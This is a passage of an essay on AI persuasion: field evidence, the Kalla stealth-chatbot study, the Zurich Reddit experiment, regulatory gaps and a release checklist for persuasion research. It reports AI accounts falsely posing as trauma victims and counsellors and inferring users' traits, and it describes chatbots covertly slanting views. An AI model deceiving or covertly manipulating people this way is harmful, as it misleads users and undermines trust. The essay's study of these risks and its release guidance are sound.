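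How much restraint is worthwhile depends on how much damage persuasive AI can do in practice. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that it has left almost no trace so far. The essay appeared two weeks after the American midterm elections and relies on three main pieces of evidence:

- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this and lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.
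- When one campaign had chatbots send text messages to voters, only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.
- OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns, from 2024, described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

The election result is the weakest evidence. An AI-generated advertisement may simply be a cheaper video, and the Republicans might have lost by more without it. The text messages are more informative. If the campaign had contacted 100,000 voters, 1,700 would have replied and between 170 and 340 would have had a long conversation. Even a very persuasive chatbot can't change many votes when it talks to so few people. The OpenAI report is old and covers only operations that the company caught, which may have been the clumsier ones.

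Tadepalli adds that many influence operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. If that is typical, these operators lack readers, and more persuasive writing would not help them much.

Others had reached similar conclusions before Tadepalli's essay. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments and places AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader.

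Nine days after the essay, Kalla (2026) reported a direct test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the 0.36 from the single conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

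This is the best evidence so far on what a slanted chatbot might do in everyday use, and it is fairly reassuring. But it covers only one policy, and part of the gap may come from the effect fading over time, if Kalla measured the effect of the open conversation soon after it took place. If ten million people used the chatbot, a shift of 1 percentage point would still be 100,000 people. Only someone who controls a popular chatbot could achieve that, so the main worry would be the companies that run them.

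All of this evidence concerns operators or chatbots that have to find an audience. It is much less informative about writing assistance, where a real person publishes the text and their friends, colleagues or followers are already paying attention. If a model slants or exaggerates what that person says, the difficulty of finding an audience does not protect these readers.

The evidence suggests that many researchers misjudge which findings would help propagandists if published. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion would cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful, but it doesn't give propagandists a new kind of power. If getting people's attention is the main obstacle, a ranking of persuasive prompts will help a propagandist less than a method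 for getting false claims into AI search results. In that case, Liu and colleagues had more reason for caution than Roy did.

### When the test itself does harm

A persuasion study can harm people before it is published. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. To personalise some of the comments, they used language models to infer the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts, without the consent of anyone on the forum. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that these accounts posted.

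The team informed the moderators in March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the draft paper was no longer publicly available.

The accounts often pretended to be people with relevant experience. Linch's examples include a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal, professional or social identity, and every claim was false because the writer was a program. People who replied sincerely had sympathized with someone who didn't exist, and everyone on the forum now has more reason to doubt strangers who describe trauma.

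Researchers learned little in return. Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments, but the archive doesn't show which model or approach produced each one. Other researchers can therefore study what the deception looked like but can't work out which approach changed the most minds, which is close to what a careful release would have allowed.

Linch agrees that the experiment was unethical but argues that this made it more realistic, since malicious persuaders will lie too. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds more often than 98% of the forum's users, whereas GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile when OpenAI paid people to rate its arguments. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first depends on forum users saying they had changed their minds and the second on raters' opinions of the writing. The Zurich system also wrote several replies to each post and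 published the one that an AI judge preferred, so lying may not explain its success.

Researchers can get much of this realism without deceiving strangers. Kalla exposed study participants to hidden persuasion while they used a chatbot over several weeks. Akbulut and colleagues also misled participants, telling them they were testing an investment platform or supporting a charity. But the funds, supplements and charities were imaginary, an ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work, and participants had to take a quiz at the end to confirm that they understood what had really happened.

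### Who has to test for persuasive bias

Companies decide for themselves whether persuasion belongs among the dangers they test for. OpenAI included it in the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, but removed it in April 2025 and left the problem to rules on how people may use the models. According to King, Google DeepMind has instead added an "exploratory" threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm. Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests persuasion under its own risk framework.

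DeepMind's threshold applies to direct conversations between people and AI. Akbulut and colleagues likewise did not assess whether models could be used to write material for influence campaigns. A model that makes millions of people's posts slightly more slanted would probably not reach the threshold, because nobody talks to it about changing their mind and no single edit does severe harm.

EU law has a similar gap. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make informed decisions, as Jaidka and Ahmed summarise it. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only where the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. An unintended lean that a model picked up in training would be hard to describe as purposeful. A small change in many people's opinions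 might count as significant harm to a group, but that would be hard to argue. The ban also doesn't require developers to measure slant.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers harmful manipulation too, but it is voluntary. Akbulut and colleagues note that it also defines manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. The Digital Services Act probably doesn't close the gap either, as Tsirtsis and colleagues argue, because slanted text need not be illegal or false. So nobody in the EU seems to have a clear legal duty to test whether a writing assistant slants its users' opinions. For now, researchers do most of this testing, and they also have to decide what to release.

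### A release checklist

Some of these decisions are easier to make before the study begins. On dangerous subjects, such as recruitment to terrorism, researchers can measure whether a model *tries* to persuade without measuring whether it succeeds. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* takes this approach, partly because experiments on people would be hard to justify. Such a test exposes nobody to the arguments and does not rank them by how well they work.

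For everything else, a good general test is whether a competent person with an ordinary chatbot could produce the same thing in an afternoon. If so, withholding it achieves little. These are reasonable defaults for the rest:

| Material | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Study design, questions, scoring rules and the judge's error rates | Publish | Others can't check the results without them, and they help very little with persuading anyone |
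| Average effects for each model, including null results | Publish | Users and regulators need to know how large the problem is |
| Arrangements for consent and debriefing, and any complaints | Publish | Readers can judge whether the study harmed its participants |
| Scorers that pick the most faithful draft | Publish | Developers of writing tools need them, and asking a model to exaggerate is easier than reversing one |
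| A prompt or weakness that a company can fix | Tell the company first and publish after a fixed period | The company gets time to act but can't bury the finding |
| Results for each issue and group of readers | Share on request | They help to test safeguards but also identify promising targets |
| The persuasive texts | Share on request, without showing which worked best | Others can check them for slant and errors |
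| Individual participants' answers | Share on request, with identifying details removed | Others can repeat the analysis without exposing anyone |
| Optimised prompts, and models or scorers trained to maximise belief shift | Withhold from the public, but let developers and safety institutes test them | They save a propagandist the cost of the research |
| Predictions of which individuals are easiest to persuade | Withhold | Hardly any safeguard needs them, and they could harm the people they describe |

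A third party, such as a university data archive, should handle the requests, because researchers may be reluctant to help their critics. The archive should record who received what and for what purpose. The researchers should also set a date for reviewing whatever they withhold, since a prompt that gives a propagandist an advantage today may no longer do so once newer models write equally persuasive text without it.
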